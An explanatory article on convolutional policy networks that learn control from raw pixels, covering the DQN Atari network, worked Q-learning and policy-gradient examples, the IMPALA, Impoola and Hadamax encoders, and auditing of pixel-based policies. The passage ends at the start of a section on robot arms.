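# Convolutional policy networks: learning control from raw pixels in reinforcement learning

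## Learning to act from images: the background

A convolutional policy network is a neural network that takes images as input and outputs actions. The images may be frames of a video game or pictures from a robot's camera, and the actions may be joystick moves or motor commands. "Convolutional" refers to layers that scan the image with small filters. The network learns by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. Nobody labels the correct action for each image.

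Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one convolutional network design on seven Atari 2600 games. The network received only the video, the reward, a signal when the game ended and the set of possible actions. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. An engineer who gives a controller the ball's position and speed knows which quantities it receives, but when the input is raw pixels, the engineer has to find out afterwards what the network has learned to extract from them.

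### Agents, rewards and values

The example throughout is the Atari game Pong. Two paddles slide up and down at the left and right edges of the screen, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. The *agent* is the program that plays. At each time step it receives an *observation* (the screen), chooses an *action* (up, down or stay) and receives a *reward*: +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, otherwise 0. Its *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions.

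Most rewards in Pong are zero, and a well-placed return pays off only many steps later. In some games, as Mnih and colleagues note, the feedback on an action can take thousands of steps to arrive. The agent's objective is therefore the *return*, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point won 20 steps from now counts as 0.82, and a point 500 steps away counts as less than 0.01.

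A *value function* is the network's estimate of the future return from the current situation. When the ball is heading for a corner the paddle cannot reach in time, a good value function is already low, although the point is not yet lost. An *action-value*, written Q, is the same estimate if a particular action is taken now.

### How reward changes the weights

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. For any output, a standard calculation called backpropagation finds how much a slight increase in each weight would change that output. Training uses reward to decide whether to adjust the weights to raise or lower the output.

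In value learning, the network has one output per action, its Q estimate for that action. Suppose it rates "up" at 0.50. The agent moves up, the reward is 0, and in the next situation the best-rated action stands at 0.70. A better estimate for "up" would have been 0 + 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693, so the old one was 0.193 too low. Each weight then changes by

learning rate × error × effect of the weight on the estimate.

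With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight whose effect is 2 goes up by 0.0386. If it were the only weight, the estimate would rise from 0.50 to about 0.58, part of the way to the target. This method is Q-learning, which Mnih and colleagues adapted. When somebody scores, the target includes a real reward of +1 or −1, and repeated updates pass that value back to the situations that led up to the point. During play, the agent makes some moves at random so that it keeps trying alternatives, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih and colleagues started with only random moves and reduced their share to one in ten over the first million frames.

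Policy gradients adjust the action probabilities directly. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic recipe, called REINFORCE. After each trial, every weight changes by

learning rate × (reward − baseline) × effect of the weight on the log-probability of the chosen action.

The baseline is a reference level, such as a running average of past rewards. A reward above the baseline makes the chosen action more likely next time, and a reward below it makes the action less likely. For example, the smallest possible policy, a single unit with one input fixed at 1, might give "up" a probability of 0.30. If it chooses "down" and loses the point, then with a baseline of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.15 and the probability of "up" rises to 0.33. If "down" wins the point instead, the probability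 of "up" falls to 0.27.

A single update of this kind is mostly noise. Williams proved that the average update never points towards lower expected reward, and that with one learning rate for all weights it points exactly along the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The method extends to whole episodes with one reward at the end, but that reward multiplies the contribution of every action in the episode. A lost rally counts against all its moves, including the good ones, and the updates favour good moves only when averaged over many rallies. Many systems reduce the noise by learning a value function alongside the policy. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the 2016 algorithm A3C as an example of a method that learns both.

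Neither update rule has a term for the ball, so if another part of the screen predicts reward equally well during training, the weights attached to it can grow just as readily. Such a cue is called a *shortcut*. It predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about, so a policy that relies on it fails when that correlation no longer holds.

### What a convolution does to a bright pixel

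A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights, called a *filter* or kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies every filter weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). Because it uses the same weights everywhere, the network doesn't have to learn separately what a ball looks like in every place, as it would if each pixel had its own weight.

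Here a 3 by 3 filter passes over a 5 by 5 image that is black (0, drawn as a dot) except for one ball pixel (1).

```
Filter          Image A         Response A

-1 -1 -1        . . . . .        8 -1  0
-1  8 -1        . 1 . . .       -1 -1  0
-1 -1 -1        . . . . .        0  0  0
                . . . . .
                . . . . .

                Image B         Response B

                . . . . .        0 -1  8
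                . . . 1 .        0 -1 -1
                . . . . .        0  0  0
                . . . . .
                . . . . .
```

The filter fits into the image at three positions across and three down, so the response is a 3 by 3 grid. The response is 8 where the filter's centre lies on the ball. Most networks then apply a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so only the 8 remains. In image B, the ball and the 8 are both two columns further right. The output shifts with the input, a property called *equivariance*.

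*Invariance*, by contrast, means that the output stays the same when the input shifts. For example, the largest number in the whole response is 8 for both image A and image B. That number is enough to detect a ball, but it can't guide a paddle because it doesn't indicate where the ball is. Controllers usually need this position information, which image classifiers can often discard.

The equivariance is also less exact than it appears in the example. If the ball is in the top left corner, the filter's centre never reaches it. The only response is −1, which the rectifier turns into 0, so the output no longer shows the ball. Padding, which adds a border of zeros around the image, fixes this.

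*Stride* is the distance the filter moves between positions. For an image of width i, a filter of width k, padding p and stride s, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, with the fraction rounded down. In the example, a stride of 2 shrinks the response to 2 by 2, which is equivalent to computing the full response and keeping every other row and column. The 8 is kept when the ball is positioned as in image A, but if the ball moves one column to the right, the 8 falls in a column that the stride skips. Practical networks reduce this problem by using many larger, overlapping filters.

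*Pooling* also shrinks the grid, by summarising each small window with one number. Max pooling keeps the largest. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) runs a 3 by 3 window over a 4 by 4 grid of the numbers 0 to 15; without overlap, the window fits once and returns 10. Pooling has no weights to learn. It adds a little invariance, since a ball can move a pixel within the window without changing the maximum, but it loses the same amount of precision about position.

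A layer normally has many filters, and the responses of one filter at every image position form a *channel*. One channel might respond to small bright dots and another to vertical bars. Each filter in the next layer runs over all these channels and adds the results, so it can combine "dot" and "bar" to detect "ball near paddle". The *receptive field* of a unit is the patch of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer of the example, it is 3 by 3 pixels. Units in a second 3 by 3 layer have a receptive field of 5 by 5, or 7 by 7 if the first layer uses a stride of 2.

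The convolutional layers usually make up the *encoder*, the part of the network that turns the image into an internal description. In many designs, fully connected layers follow, with a separate weight for each channel at each position. These weights let the location of a response affect the choice of action. For example, a response of 8 near the top of the grid can add to the score for "up", and the same response near the bottom can add to the score for "down".

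### One moment of Pong, two inputs

A *pixel-based policy* receives the raw image. Mnih and colleagues converted each screen to an 84 by 84 greyscale picture and stacked the last four, which makes 28,224 numbers per decision. A *feature-based policy* might receive the same moment as six named quantities:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Ball, column | 52 |
| Ball, row (counted from the top) | 30 |
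| Ball, horizontal speed | +2 per frame |
| Ball, vertical speed | −1 per frame |
| Own paddle, row | 41 |
| Opponent's paddle, row | 33 |

A person can work out the right move from this table. If the agent's paddle is at column 74, the ball reaches that column in 11 frames at row 19, so the paddle has to move up. If the vertical speed were reversed to +1, the ball would arrive at row 41, where the paddle already is, and the right move would be to stay.

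A single Pong screen shows the positions of the ball and paddles but not the ball's velocity, so it looks the same whichever way the ball is moving. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses Pong to illustrate this problem, called partial observability, in which the observation does not fully determine the state of the game. Stacking consecutive frames solves the problem for Pong. A filter over stacked frames has a separate grid of weights for each frame. If it has a positive weight one pixel left of centre for the older frame and another at the centre for the newer one, it responds most strongly when the ball has moved one pixel to the right.

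Hausknecht and Stone looked at the 49 Atari games in the best-known benchmark and could not identify one that remained partially observable with a stack of four frames. However, a stack is not enough for any game that depends on an event further back than the oldest frame.

The alternative to stacking frames is to give the network memory. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of the Atari network with an LSTM, a layer that carries numbers forward from one time step to the next, and gave the network one frame at a time. They tested it on a version of Pong in which each screen went blank with probability one half. The network played well, although its convolutional layers could not detect motion from single frames. Individual LSTM units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing it. In a comparison network with a ten-frame stack and no memory, most first-layer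 filters responded only to the paddle, but some second-layer filters already responded to a ball moving in a particular direction. On nine ordinary Atari games, memory had no consistent advantage. The network scored 2,875 with memory and 519 without it on Frostbite, but 3,269 with memory and 6,923 without it on Beam Rider. Memory also makes the network more complicated to inspect, because the same screen can lead to different actions depending on what came before.

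A policy given named features can still face partial observability. A list of positions without speeds leaves out motion, just as a single frame does. A short input can also be hard to read. The Atari console's 128 bytes of memory completely describe a game's state, as Hausknecht and Stone point out, but the bytes have no labels. Someone has to choose the quantities to list, name them and measure them correctly, and a mistake in any of these steps can make the policy go wrong.

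### Three questions for an auditor

Auditing a policy means asking what information it uses, why it chooses a given action, and what it will do on untested inputs. A high score is not enough to answer any of these questions. *STACHE* (2025), which proposes a way of explaining single decisions, notes that total reward does not reveal the logic behind individual actions.

To check whether the policy uses the opponent's row, an auditor can change that number in the six-number list, hold the other five fixed and see whether the action changes. The pixel input has no entry for the opponent, so the auditor has to edit a region of the picture or compute a saliency map (a heat map that estimates how much each region affects the output), and then judge what the region stands for. Some explanation tools need named inputs that a person can interpret. Saulières describes one, PolicyExplainer, which answers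 "why", "why not" and "when" questions in terms of state features. Other work in the same survey first converts images into objects or yes-or-no attributes.

To explain why a policy chose an action, *STACHE* proposes testing how far the situation can vary before the action changes and finding the smallest change that would alter it. In the Pong table, reversing one speed turns "up" into "stay", and a policy that tracks the ball's path should respond this way. With pixel input, the smallest change to the 28,224 values that flips the action may be a faint scatter of grey that no game of Pong could produce. An auditor can still redraw the ball in all four frames so that it moves the other way, which takes more work but yields the same kind of answer. An auditor may also want to explain a habit, such as drifting to the top of the screen whenever the ball is far away. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and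 colleagues, 2026) defines such a behaviour as a function that assigns a number to a whole policy, so that one can measure how strongly the policy shows it and then ask why.

The number of input variables matters most when judging how a policy will behave in situations where it hasn't been tested. With two named variables, an auditor can see the entire policy in a plot. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reproduces one that shows a policy over a pole's angle and the speed of its tip. A policy with six variables is too complex to plot in full on a page, but each variable has a known range, so an auditor can at least state which combinations a mathematical check covers. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) wrote policies as short programs that could be formally verified, though its experiments used only symbolic inputs and left perceptual inputs such as images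 for later. With pixels, it is hard even to specify which possible images count as Pong screens. Explanations of a policy can also fail in untested situations, whatever the input. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) observes that summaries of a policy often come from a limited set of recorded episodes and typically lack a formal way to evaluate how well they apply to new situations.

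## The Atari network and the deeper encoders that followed

The most copied convolutional policy network is the deep Q-network (DQN), which the AI company DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015. It is a larger version of the 2013 network from the previous section, with three convolutional layers instead of two. About 95% of its weights are in a single layer after the convolutional layers, and much of the research on pixel encoders between 2024 and 2026 has been about that layer.

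### From the screen to the input

An Atari 2600 picture is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with a palette of 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues converted it to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They cropped it because their GPU code for convolutions accepted only square images. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, trace today's standard input sizes to such constraints. Later benchmarks kept 84 by 84, or picked something similar, without testing whether it was a good choice.

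Shrinking the picture roughly halves both dimensions, so an object two pixels wide on the screen ends up about one pixel wide. Turning it grey merges colours of equal brightness. The network can't recover what these steps remove. Skipping frames can also remove information. To save computing time, the agent received only every fourth frame and repeated its last action in between. This made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible because of the timing of their blinking, so Mnih and colleagues switched to every third frame for that game. An audit of a pixel-based policy should therefore include the images that reach the network, which may differ from what a person sees on the screen.

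The input stacks four frames, with three skipped between each neighbouring pair, so it spans 12 frames of the game, or 0.2 seconds at the console's 60 frames per second.

### Three convolutional layers and one very large one

The 2015 network has the following layers. The last row assumes 18 possible actions, the most that any Atari game uses.

| Layer | Filters | Output | Receptive field | Weights |
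|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8 × 8 | 8,192 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 20 × 20 | 32,768 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36 × 36 | 36,864 |
| Fully connected | none | 512 | whole image | 1,605,632 |
| Output | none | 18 | whole image | 9,216 |

The widths follow from the formula in the previous section: (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20, then (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9, then (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7. As for the weights, a filter runs over every channel beneath it. A filter in the first layer covers 8 × 8 pixels in each of four frames, so it has 256 weights, and 32 such filters have 8,192. (The table leaves out the one constant that each filter or unit adds to its sum, fewer than 700 numbers in all.)

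The last convolutional layer outputs 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers. The network then *flattens* this block into one long list and connects every number to each of 512 units. These connections take 1,605,632 weights, 94.9% of the network's 1,692,672. All the filters together account for 4.6%. The 2013 network had an even larger share of its weights in the fully connected layer. It had 16 and 32 filters in its two convolutional layers and 256 units after them, so by the same calculation the fully connected layer held 663,552 of about 680,000 weights, or roughly 98%.

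The receptive fields grow because each layer combines neighbouring patches. First-layer patches are 8 pixels wide and start 4 pixels apart, so a filter four units wide in the second layer spans 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels. Second-layer patches start 8 pixels apart, so a filter three units wide in the last convolutional layer spans 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels.

A 36-pixel patch is less than half the width of the image, which limits what a filter can detect. In the Pong position from the previous section, the ball was at column 52 and the agent's paddle at column 74. Both fit into one patch, so a channel in the last convolutional layer could respond to "ball above paddle". If the ball were at column 30, no patch would contain both, and the network could combine the two only in the fully connected layer.

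In that layer the network stops sharing weights across the image. Each of the 49 positions in the 7 by 7 grid has 64 × 512 = 32,768 weights of its own. An update changes each weight in proportion to its input, so when a channel's response at some position is zero, the weights leading from it don't change. The network therefore has to learn how to respond to a ball separately for different parts of the screen, even though its filters need to learn only once what a ball looks like.

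An auditor also loses track of image location in this layer. Each of the 3,136 numbers has an address, such as channel 12, row 3, column 5, that corresponds to a known patch of the image, but each of the 512 units that follow combines numbers from all the addresses.

### What the loss asks of the filters

Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's estimates are. For DQN it is the square of the error from the previous section's account of Q-learning:

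loss = (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − Q of the action taken)²

An older copy of the weights supplies the "best Q" term, so the target doesn't shift with every update. Only the output for the chosen action enters the formula. Backpropagation carries the error down to the filters, and since a first-layer filter applies the same weights at 400 positions, its update sums the contributions from all 400.

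Like the update rules in the previous section, this formula has no term for balls, paddles or enemies. Two networks that give the same Q estimates have the same loss, even if one is easier to interpret because it has a channel for the ball, while the other represents it across ten channels that also respond to the paddle.

The loss also provides no training signal for distinctions that don't affect future reward. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1 so that they could use the same learning rate for all games. An enemy worth 100 points then counts the same as one worth 10, and the network can treat the two as one kind of object unless they behave differently. They acknowledged that this could make the agent play worse.

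The network's value estimate can track objects that do affect reward. In a 30-frame stretch of Seaquest, a submarine game, the estimate jumped when an enemy appeared on the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back after the enemy disappeared. The network had been given no labels for enemies or torpedoes. This single stretch of play is limited evidence, though, because it shows that the estimate changed with these events but not which pixels it depended on.

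Some of DQN's competitors had much more help with objects. HNeat, a method that evolves networks instead of training them by gradients, came in two versions. One used a hand-built detector that supplied the location and type of each object on the screen, which makes it close to a feature-based policy. The other used eight colour channels, each of which served as a map of one kind of object. The scores that Mnih and colleagues published for the 2013 network allow a comparison:

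| Game | Random play, average | DQN, average | Human | DQN, best episode | HNeat with object detector, best | HNeat with colour channels, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 5,184 | 3,616 | 1,332 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 225 | 52 | 4 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 661 | 106 | 91 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 21 | 19 | −16 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 4,500 | 1,800 | 1,325 |
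| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 1,740 | 920 | 800 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 1,075 | 1,720 | 1,145 |

HNeat did much better with the object detector, scoring 19 in Pong with it and −16 without it. DQN used four grey frames and no detector, yet its best episode scored higher than HNeat's in every game except Space Invaders. The methods differ in more than their inputs, so we can't tell from the table whether named objects help in general. The results do show that reward alone was enough to train useful filters, and that supplying object positions didn't guarantee good play. DQN scored far below the human player in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to the long-range strategy these games require.

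### Forty-nine games

Neural networks had a poor reputation among games researchers before this work. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls a widespread view that they were too slow and too inaccurate to be useful in games. The 2015 results did a lot to change that. According to a summary by two members of the team, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games, with the same architecture and training settings throughout. In more than half of the games, it reached over 75% of the level of a professional human tester, on this scale:

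100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The formula gives 232% for Pong and 6% for Seaquest when applied to the 2013 scores above, so a "human level" figure across many games does not show how widely the scores vary between them.

In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and knocked out bricks from the back. Such results also depended on experience replay, a technique in which the system stored its past play and learned from random samples of it during training. Without replay, consecutive updates would come from nearly identical frames. An agent whose current best move was "left" would also collect examples mostly from the left side of the screen and base its next updates on them. Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

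Later agents surpassed these scores long ago. The scores also don't show whether an agent can cope with an altered version of its game, which researchers later tested in Pong.

### The IMPALA encoder

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a system for training one agent on many tasks at once. Many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network in large batches. This setup was fast enough to make a deeper network practical. The paper's encoder, usually called Impala or Impala-CNN, has since become the default in much of the field.

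It consists of three blocks in a row. Each block starts with a 3 by 3 convolution at stride 1, followed by max pooling at stride 2, which halves the width and height. Then come two *residual* units with two 3 by 3 convolutions each. That makes five convolutional layers per block and 15 in all. A residual unit adds the result of its convolutions to its own input:

output = input + convolutions(input)

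If the convolutions output zero, the input passes through unchanged. An added layer therefore doesn't have to relearn what the layers before it extracted, and during training the error has a direct path back to the early layers.

The Atari network shrinks the image by moving its filters several pixels at a time. In the one-pixel example of the previous section, a stride of 2 could skip the position where the ball produces a response of 8. The Impala encoder computes the response at every position and then takes the largest in each window, so it keeps the 8 but loses some precision about where it was.

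Espeholt and colleagues compared a shallow and a deep network under the same training system. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, the shallow network had two convolutional layers and 1.2 million parameters, and the deep one had 15 layers and 1.6 million parameters. With each task's score capped at 100%, the shallow network reached 37.1% of human level and the deep one 46.5%. On 57 Atari games, with a separate agent for each, increasing the convolutional layers from three to 15 raised the mean score from 466.4% to 957.6% of human level. The same change raised the mean score of A3C, an older algorithm, from 285.9% to 503.6%.

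The Atari means should be read with caution because a few games with enormous scores can dominate them. When a single IMPALA agent learned all 57 games, its mean score was 176.9% but its median was only 59.7%. On DMLab-30, the training algorithm mattered at least as much as depth: A3C with the deep encoder scored 23.8%, well below IMPALA with the shallow one. Still, the deeper encoder outperformed the shallow one in every like-for-like comparison, with only a third more parameters on DMLab-30. This largely explains why it replaced the 2015 design in so many projects.

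Depth makes the channels harder to interpret. Trumpp and colleagues calculate a receptive field of 141 pixels for the last layer of the Impala encoder, more than twice the width of the 64 by 64 images it often processes. A response in the top right corner of the 2015 network's last grid can only come from the top right of the image, but in the Impala encoder it can in principle depend on any pixel in such an image, so an auditor has to test whether it mostly reflects what is nearby.

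### Flattening as a bottleneck

The deeper encoder still flattens its output, as the older one did. For a 64 × 64 colour image, the three blocks output an 8 × 8 grid with 32 channels, or 2,048 numbers, which a fully connected layer maps to 256 units. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) counted 626,256 parameters in the whole network, 83.76% of them in this layer. The 15 convolutional layers have 97,600 in total.

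Widening the fully connected layer made reinforcement learning agents that learn from pixels perform worse, whereas larger networks usually do better in image classification. One effective remedy was a *mixture of experts*, which replaces a layer with several smaller networks, called experts, with the input divided among them. *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) investigated why this remedy worked.

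Experts need their input in separate pieces, called *tokens*. In a language model, a token is usually a word or part of one. In an image encoder, the designer has to choose what a token is, and the scheme that worked best makes one token from each grid position. The 7 × 7 × 64 output of the 2015 network becomes 49 tokens of 64 numbers each. The same weights process every token, whereas the flattened version has separate weights for each position.

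Sokar and colleagues varied one component at a time, using Rainbow, an improved descendant of DQN, on 20 Atari games with five training runs per game. A single enlarged expert did about as well as several, so the number of experts couldn't be the explanation. Each expert has a fixed number of input slots, and each slot holds a weighted average of all the tokens. Cutting the number of slots to a tenth also made little difference. The tokens themselves did matter. In one experiment without experts, the network processed the tokens separately and then summed or averaged the results, and that alone could significantly improve a reduced version of Rainbow.

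In another test, they shuffled the encoder's output in a fixed way before cutting it into tokens, so that a token no longer held the channel responses from one place. This scheme performed worst of all. The same shuffle wouldn't affect a fully connected layer, because it has a separate weight for every input. Flattening therefore discards the information about which numbers belong to the same place, and the network has to relearn it from reward. Plain DQN showed no significant gain from tokens, however. Sokar and colleagues suspect that part of the reason for the difference is that Rainbow predicts a whole distribution of returns instead of a single number.

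Trumpp and colleagues came upon the same layer by accident. They were experimenting with pruning, the removal of weights during training, when a programming mistake cut the layer after the flattening to a tiny fraction of its size and left the rest of the network alone. The agent still performed well. Their encoder, Impoola, replaces the flattening with *global average pooling*, which reduces each channel to its average over the whole grid:

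average of channel c = (sum of its responses at all positions) / (height × width)

Most of the experiments use twice the original number of channels. At that size, pooling cuts the network from 1,441,680 parameters to 409,488, and the share of parameters in the layer after the encoder falls from 72.75% to 4.06%.

Agents using the encoders trained on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, and then played unseen levels. They learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than Impala, with 35% fewer parameters. In the easy version of the games, the two had similar scores on the training levels, so the gain there was mainly in generalization.

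Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, independently proposed the same change and did more to identify which part of the network causes the harm. When they enlarged every layer of a network by a factor of four, its Atari scores fell. When they enlarged only the first fully connected layer, to reach the same total number of parameters, the scores fell by almost the same amount. They also found that pruning only this layer worked better than pruning the whole network. In their comparison, global average pooling outperformed pruning, a mixture with a single expert and two techniques for stabilizing training. It also improved results on the full set of 60 Atari games.

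Pooling even helped the 2015 encoder. At that network's original size, pooling would cut the fully connected layer from 1,605,632 weights to 64 × 512 = 32,768, and the whole network from 1.69 million weights to about 120,000.

Researchers agree less on why the flattened layer does harm. They often measure the share of *dormant* neurons, whose output stays close to zero. Sokar and Castro found many of them in the fully connected part of an enlarged Rainbow network and few in the encoder. With PPO on Procgen, Trumpp and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons in the layer after the encoder ended up the same with and without pooling. In an early convolutional layer, however, dormant neurons increased in Impala and decreased in Impoola. They suspect that the oversized layer disturbs the error signal passed back to the early filters. The two findings come from different algorithms and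 games, and neither establishes a cause.

### How a policy can steer after averaging

It seems strange for a controller to discard position by averaging. The two images in the previous section's example would have the same average, 8/9 or about 0.89, just as they had the same maximum.

Pooling can work if the encoder computes the relevant spatial relation before averaging. Suppose one channel responds wherever a ball is above a paddle, and another wherever a ball is below one. If the first channel's average is positive and the second's is zero, the policy can move up, even though the averages don't reveal where on the screen the ball and paddle are. The Impala encoder's wide receptive field makes it possible to compute such relations. Trumpp and colleagues point out that convolutions can also pick up absolute position from the border of zeros that padding adds. Some position information can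 therefore survive pooling.

Their measurements fit this explanation. In the game Bigfish, where the agent's fish swims freely across a fixed screen, they moved the fish and the other characters together by a few pixels, kept the background still and recorded how much the action probabilities changed. The characters' relative positions stayed the same, so the probabilities shouldn't change much if the policy depends only on those positions. Impala's changed substantially, while Impoola's remained fairly stable.

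In CoinRun and Ninja, the view stays centred on the agent, so an object's position on the screen gives its position relative to the agent. A network that keeps positions should do well in these games, and Impala did have an advantage in both, especially early in training. The advantage shrank in the hard versions, where training lasted longer and Impoola finished ahead. Trumpp and colleagues also tried a compromise that averages each quarter of the grid separately. It matched Impala in the games with a centred agent. In the others, it beat Impala but did worse than full pooling.

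With pooling, the layer after the encoder receives only one number per channel, 32 in the basic design, so an auditor can try to work out what each one represents. The average also weights every position equally, which gives the policy fewer ways to develop a special rule for one corner of the screen. But a channel for "ball above paddle" is harder to recognize than a channel for "ball", and the pooled numbers alone don't show which ball or paddle is involved.

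### An argument against averages

Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025), in *Hadamax Encoding*, argue that averaging is the wrong operation because a value estimate should depend strongly on the most important features, which an average smooths out. For example, if a laser bolt activates one position in a 7 by 7 grid, the average keeps only 1/49 of that response, while a maximum would keep all of it.

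The Hadamax encoder has three convolutional layers like the 2015 network, but it shrinks the image with max pooling instead of large strides. It also computes each layer twice in parallel, with different weights, and multiplies the two results number by number, an operation called the Hadamard product. If one copy gives (2, 0, 3) and the other gives (1, 5, 2), the product is (2, 0, 6). The product is large only when both copies respond, so the layer can represent combinations of features without extra channels. Hadamax also replaces the rectifier with a smoother version that lets small negative numbers through. It flattens its final output in the traditional way.

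Kooi and colleagues built the Hadamax encoder into PQN, a fast and simplified form of Q-learning. Over 57 Atari games, it raised the median human-normalized score by 80% compared with PQN's usual encoder, and outperformed PQN with the deeper Impala encoder. Scores improved by over 100% in more than 17 games and fell by more than half in one. With Hadamax, PQN overtook Rainbow after about 90 million frames instead of about 260 million. In a test on ten games, the encoder also improved another algorithm, C51, by about 70%.

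This result and Sokar and Castro's finding that global average pooling outperforms global max pooling can both hold. Global max pooling keeps only one number per channel and loses positions, while Hadamax takes the maximum within small windows and passes on the whole grid, which preserves them. The two results also come from different algorithms. Hadamax's success is evidence against the idea that a good encoder has to be deep or has to avoid flattening.

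### Finer images

If the 84 by 84 input size merely reflected the limits of 2013 hardware, larger images might improve play. Trumpp and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a version of Procgen that draws the same games at five resolutions, from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels. Higher resolutions add detail without changing the field of view. Each score below is the mean of the middle half of the results on unseen levels, scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is optimal.

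Impoola improved steadily with resolution and reached its best score, 0.674, at 112 by 112. Impala peaked at 0.527 at 80 by 80 and then declined, so the pooled encoder's best score was 28% higher. A possible reason is the size of the layer after the encoder. With doubled channels, this layer in Impala grows from 1.05 million weights at 64 by 64 to 3.21 million at 112 by 112, because the grid expands from 8 by 8 to 14 by 14 positions. In Impoola it has 16,384 weights at any resolution.

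The largest gains came in Dodgeball and StarPilot, where the agent has to track small moving objects, and in Maze and Heist, where it has to make out distant walls and keys. Gains were small in CoinRun, Chaser and Jumper because the standard images already showed the obstacles clearly. A policy that performs badly in a game like StarPilot may therefore have a good strategy but receive images too coarse to apply it.

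Trumpp and colleagues also computed saliency maps for StarPilot. The share of pixels with little influence on Impoola's policy rose from about 0.72 at a resolution of 64 by 64 to 0.82 at 112 by 112, and the remaining influence was concentrated on the agent, nearby enemies and projectiles. Impala's policy maps stayed diffuse on unseen levels. The maps of the value estimate stayed broad for both encoders at all resolutions. These results come from a single game and one kind of map, and the pixel shares depend on a chosen threshold.

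Encoders that flatten the grid can still benefit from finer images. The standard Impala encoder did on the hard levels, and Impala also benefited when Trumpp and colleagues added a fourth block, which halves the grid once more. Its performance also improved when they made the layer after the flattening smaller. Both changes shrink the connection between the grid and the units that follow, and average pooling is the simplest way to do this. Training at 112 by 112 took about 2.7 times as long as at 64 by 64. The whole study used more than 20,000 hours on A100 GPUs and covered only Procgen and PPO.

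### Where convolutional encoders are still standard

In 2026, convolutional encoders trained from scratch remain the usual choice for reinforcement learning on game benchmarks. Trumpp and colleagues describe the Impala encoder as the standard in recent work, and newer algorithms such as PQN still use the 2015 layout. Research on simulated robots also follows Atari in using small images, typically 84 by 84 pixels in colour with three frames in a stack. In these settings a simulator can supply hundreds of millions of frames, and a small, fast network makes good use of them.

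According to Kooi and colleagues, Atari agents that learn a model of the game and use it to predict what will happen next increasingly use architectures such as transformers and diffusion models. Transformers process tokens and learn which ones to combine, while diffusion models are the technique behind many image generators.

The change has gone furthest in general-purpose robot control. Policies such as Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) and the open-source OpenVLA (2024) start from transformer image encoders pretrained on large collections of web images and text. They learn mainly from recorded demonstrations instead of reward. Their visual features come largely from pretraining, so an auditor has to consider what the web data contained as well as what the robot's task required.

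## Robot arms and simulated bodies controlled from camera images

An Atari joystick offers at most 18 actions, but a robot arm needs a continuous value for every motor, many times a second. A real arm also practices more slowly and can't generate the hundreds of millions of frames that a game simulator supplies. Much of the research on convolutional policies for robots is therefore about how to train an encoder on little experience.

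### Feature points on a camera image

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), Levine, Finn and colleagues trained a two-armed PR2 robot to hang a coat hanger on a rack, insert a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. The network received a colour image, the arm's joint angles, the pose of its hand and the corresponding velocities. It set the torques of seven joints 20 times a second. The position of the target object was available only from the image, so the network needed the camera to locate it. Without such a need, a policy with joint sensing may make little use of its camera, as a simulated arm in the next section did.

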